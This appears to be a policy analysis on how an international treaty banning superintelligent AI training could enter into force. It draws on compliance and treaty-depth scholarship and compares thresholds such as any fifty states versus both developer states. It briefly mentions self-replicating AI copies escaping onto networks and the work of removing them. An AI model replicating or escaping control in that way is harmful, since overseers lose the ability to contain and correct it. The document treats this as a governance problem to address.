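Political scientists have argued for decades about whether a treaty that nearly every state joins can require much of its members. Abram and Antonia Chayes observed that states mostly keep their treaties, and concluded that help and discussion work better than punishment. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance may only mean the treaties are shallow. They defined a treaty's depth as how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. A deeper treaty usually gives each party more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement.

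By this measure the NPT's depth varied by country, which a count of its members does not show. It was shallow for the United States and the Soviet Union, which kept their weapons and had no wish to share them, and for the many countries that could not have built nuclear weapons. It was deep for a few, such as West Germany and Australia, whose prime minister did not want to commit to 25 years without the option of building a bomb.

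The economist Scott Barrett studied why countries join an agreement when they could enjoy its benefits without joining, starting with *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In a simplified example, ten identical countries each decide whether to keep a limit. Each country that keeps it loses 3 units of welfare and provides 1 unit to every country, itself included.

- If all ten keep the limit, each gains 10 − 3 = 7. A country that quits while the other nine continue gains 9, so each is tempted to leave.
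- If the treaty takes effect with four members, each gains 4 − 3 = 1. None of the four wants to leave, because the treaty would collapse. But a fifth country gains 4 by staying out and only 5 − 3 = 2 by joining, so membership stops at four.
- If the treaty needs all ten, a country that refuses gets 0 instead of 7, so all ten should join.

A high threshold helps only if the other countries would give up the treaty when one refuses, so the last result depends on a threat that may not be believable. If one country refused, the other nine could still gain 9 − 3 = 6 each by going ahead, and the holdout would gain 9.

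That threat is fairly believable for a superintelligence ban with both developer states on the list, because neither would gain much by stopping while the other carried on. It is much less believable for a limit on replication, because countries gain from clearing self-replicating AI from their own networks whether or not others join. A strict threshold would only delay them.

The model also assumes that every country prefers a joint limit to no limit. If a government thinks it will win the race to superintelligence and control the result, no clause on entry into force will give it a reason to ratify.

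Others have questioned whether breadth and depth conflict at all. Michael Gilligan showed in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the conflict arises when all members must adopt the same policy, and can disappear when they may adopt different ones. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues (2013) examined more than 200 environmental treaties and found that specific obligations reduced membership, monitoring and enforcement did not, and offers of assistance increased it. Environmental treaties rarely affect military power, so the finding on monitoring may not apply to AI. The finding on assistance fits what most governments asked for in Geneva.

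Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1998 that a small group of committed states that admits others later tends to reach deeper cooperation than a group that starts with everyone, because newcomers have to accept an existing standard. This favours beginning with the two developer states if they are the committed ones, but at present the more committed governments are mostly elsewhere.

### Three ways to bring an AI treaty into force

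The table assumes that states have agreed on a treaty that forbids training superintelligent AI and only need to choose the condition for its entry into force. It uses the Panel's figures for each country's share of computing power, about 75% for the United States and 15% for China.

| | Any 50 states | 50 states including both developer states | Both developer states, others later |
|---|---|---|---|
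| Bound on the first day | The 50, perhaps with neither developer state | Both developer states and at least 48 others | The two developer states |
| Computing power covered at first | At most 10% without the developer states | At least 90% | About 90% |
| Who can block it | No single state | Either developer state | Either developer state |
| If one developer state stays out | The others are bound and it is not | Nobody is bound | Nobody is bound |
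| Nearest precedent | The 2017 nuclear ban | The NPT | The 1963 partial test ban |

Requiring *any 50 ratifications* would make the treaty easiest to bring into force but least likely to stop anyone from building superintelligence. If China ratified and the United States did not, China would have to halt while a rival with five times its computing power continued. The United States would likewise worry about halting while China continued. Each would wait for the other, and the treaty would likely include only countries that were not building superintelligence and could only put outside pressure on those that were.

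Under the rule *fifty including both developer states*, neither developer state would have to fear being bound without the other. The two could also deposit their ratifications on the same day, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. The drawback is that either could keep the treaty from entering into force for everyone, as the nine states that have yet to ratify the nuclear test ban treaty have done. Until the treaty entered into force, states that had signed it would still have to avoid defeating its purpose, but inspectors would have no right to enter a data centre. Waiting for the other 48 ratifications adds a smaller risk of delay.

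The treaty could take effect soonest with *the two alone*. The 1963 treaty depended only on the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and took effect 66 days after they signed it. The NPT took 20 months from signature, and the 2017 ban took three and a half years from adoption. At those speeds, an AI treaty adopted on 1 January 2028 would enter into force in March 2028, September 2029 or July 2031. AI is improving so fast that this difference could matter more than anything else in the treaty's text. But the two governments would still have to bring the others in before the next competitor caught up.

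For replication the first option looks best, because every country that removes copies does some good and 50 can do more than two.

A treaty could also set its threshold by share, as the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did. To enter into force, it needed 11 ratifications from parties that together used at least two thirds of the controlled chemicals. A two-thirds threshold for computing power would require the United States, which has 75%, but not China, which has 15%. Any threshold above 85% would require both. Unlike a list of named countries, a share threshold adjusts if a third developer state emerges. But governments would have to agree on how to count chips, and a state could dispute the count to delay the treaty.

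The best design would probably bring the treaty's duties into force in two stages. The lighter duties, such as reporting large training runs, training evaluators and removing escaped copies, could take effect after fifty ratifications. The halt on training would start once both developer states had joined. Neither state could then block the lighter duties or be required to halt alone. However, governments might settle for the lighter duties and never reach the halt.

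### What the Assembly could supply

If a treaty needs ratification by any 50 states, the General Assembly could do nearly everything except ratify it, as it did for the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons. It could then press other countries to join, though this works slowly at best. In December 1996 it voted 161 to 3 to urge states outside the NPT to join, according to UN records. Brazil abstained but joined in 1998, while India and Israel voted against and are still outside the treaty.

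If both developer states had to be among the 50 ratifiers, the Assembly would be most useful for adopting a text that both accepted but a third country was blocking in a consensus forum, as it did in 1996. It would also be most useful for funding a preparatory body from the UN budget while ratifications came in, so that the work would not depend on voluntary contributions. The Assembly should also refuse to add countries to the list of required ratifiers merely to avoid singling anyone out.

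In the third sequence, the Assembly would consider the treaty only after Washington and Beijing had written it. Other governments would have the most influence before they endorsed the text, while the two powers still wanted their support. In 1968, governments without nuclear weapons used that influence to get an article on disarmament into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they did not get a deadline. For an AI treaty, governments could ask for fixed amounts of access to permitted models, a vote on amendments and a long notice period for withdrawal.
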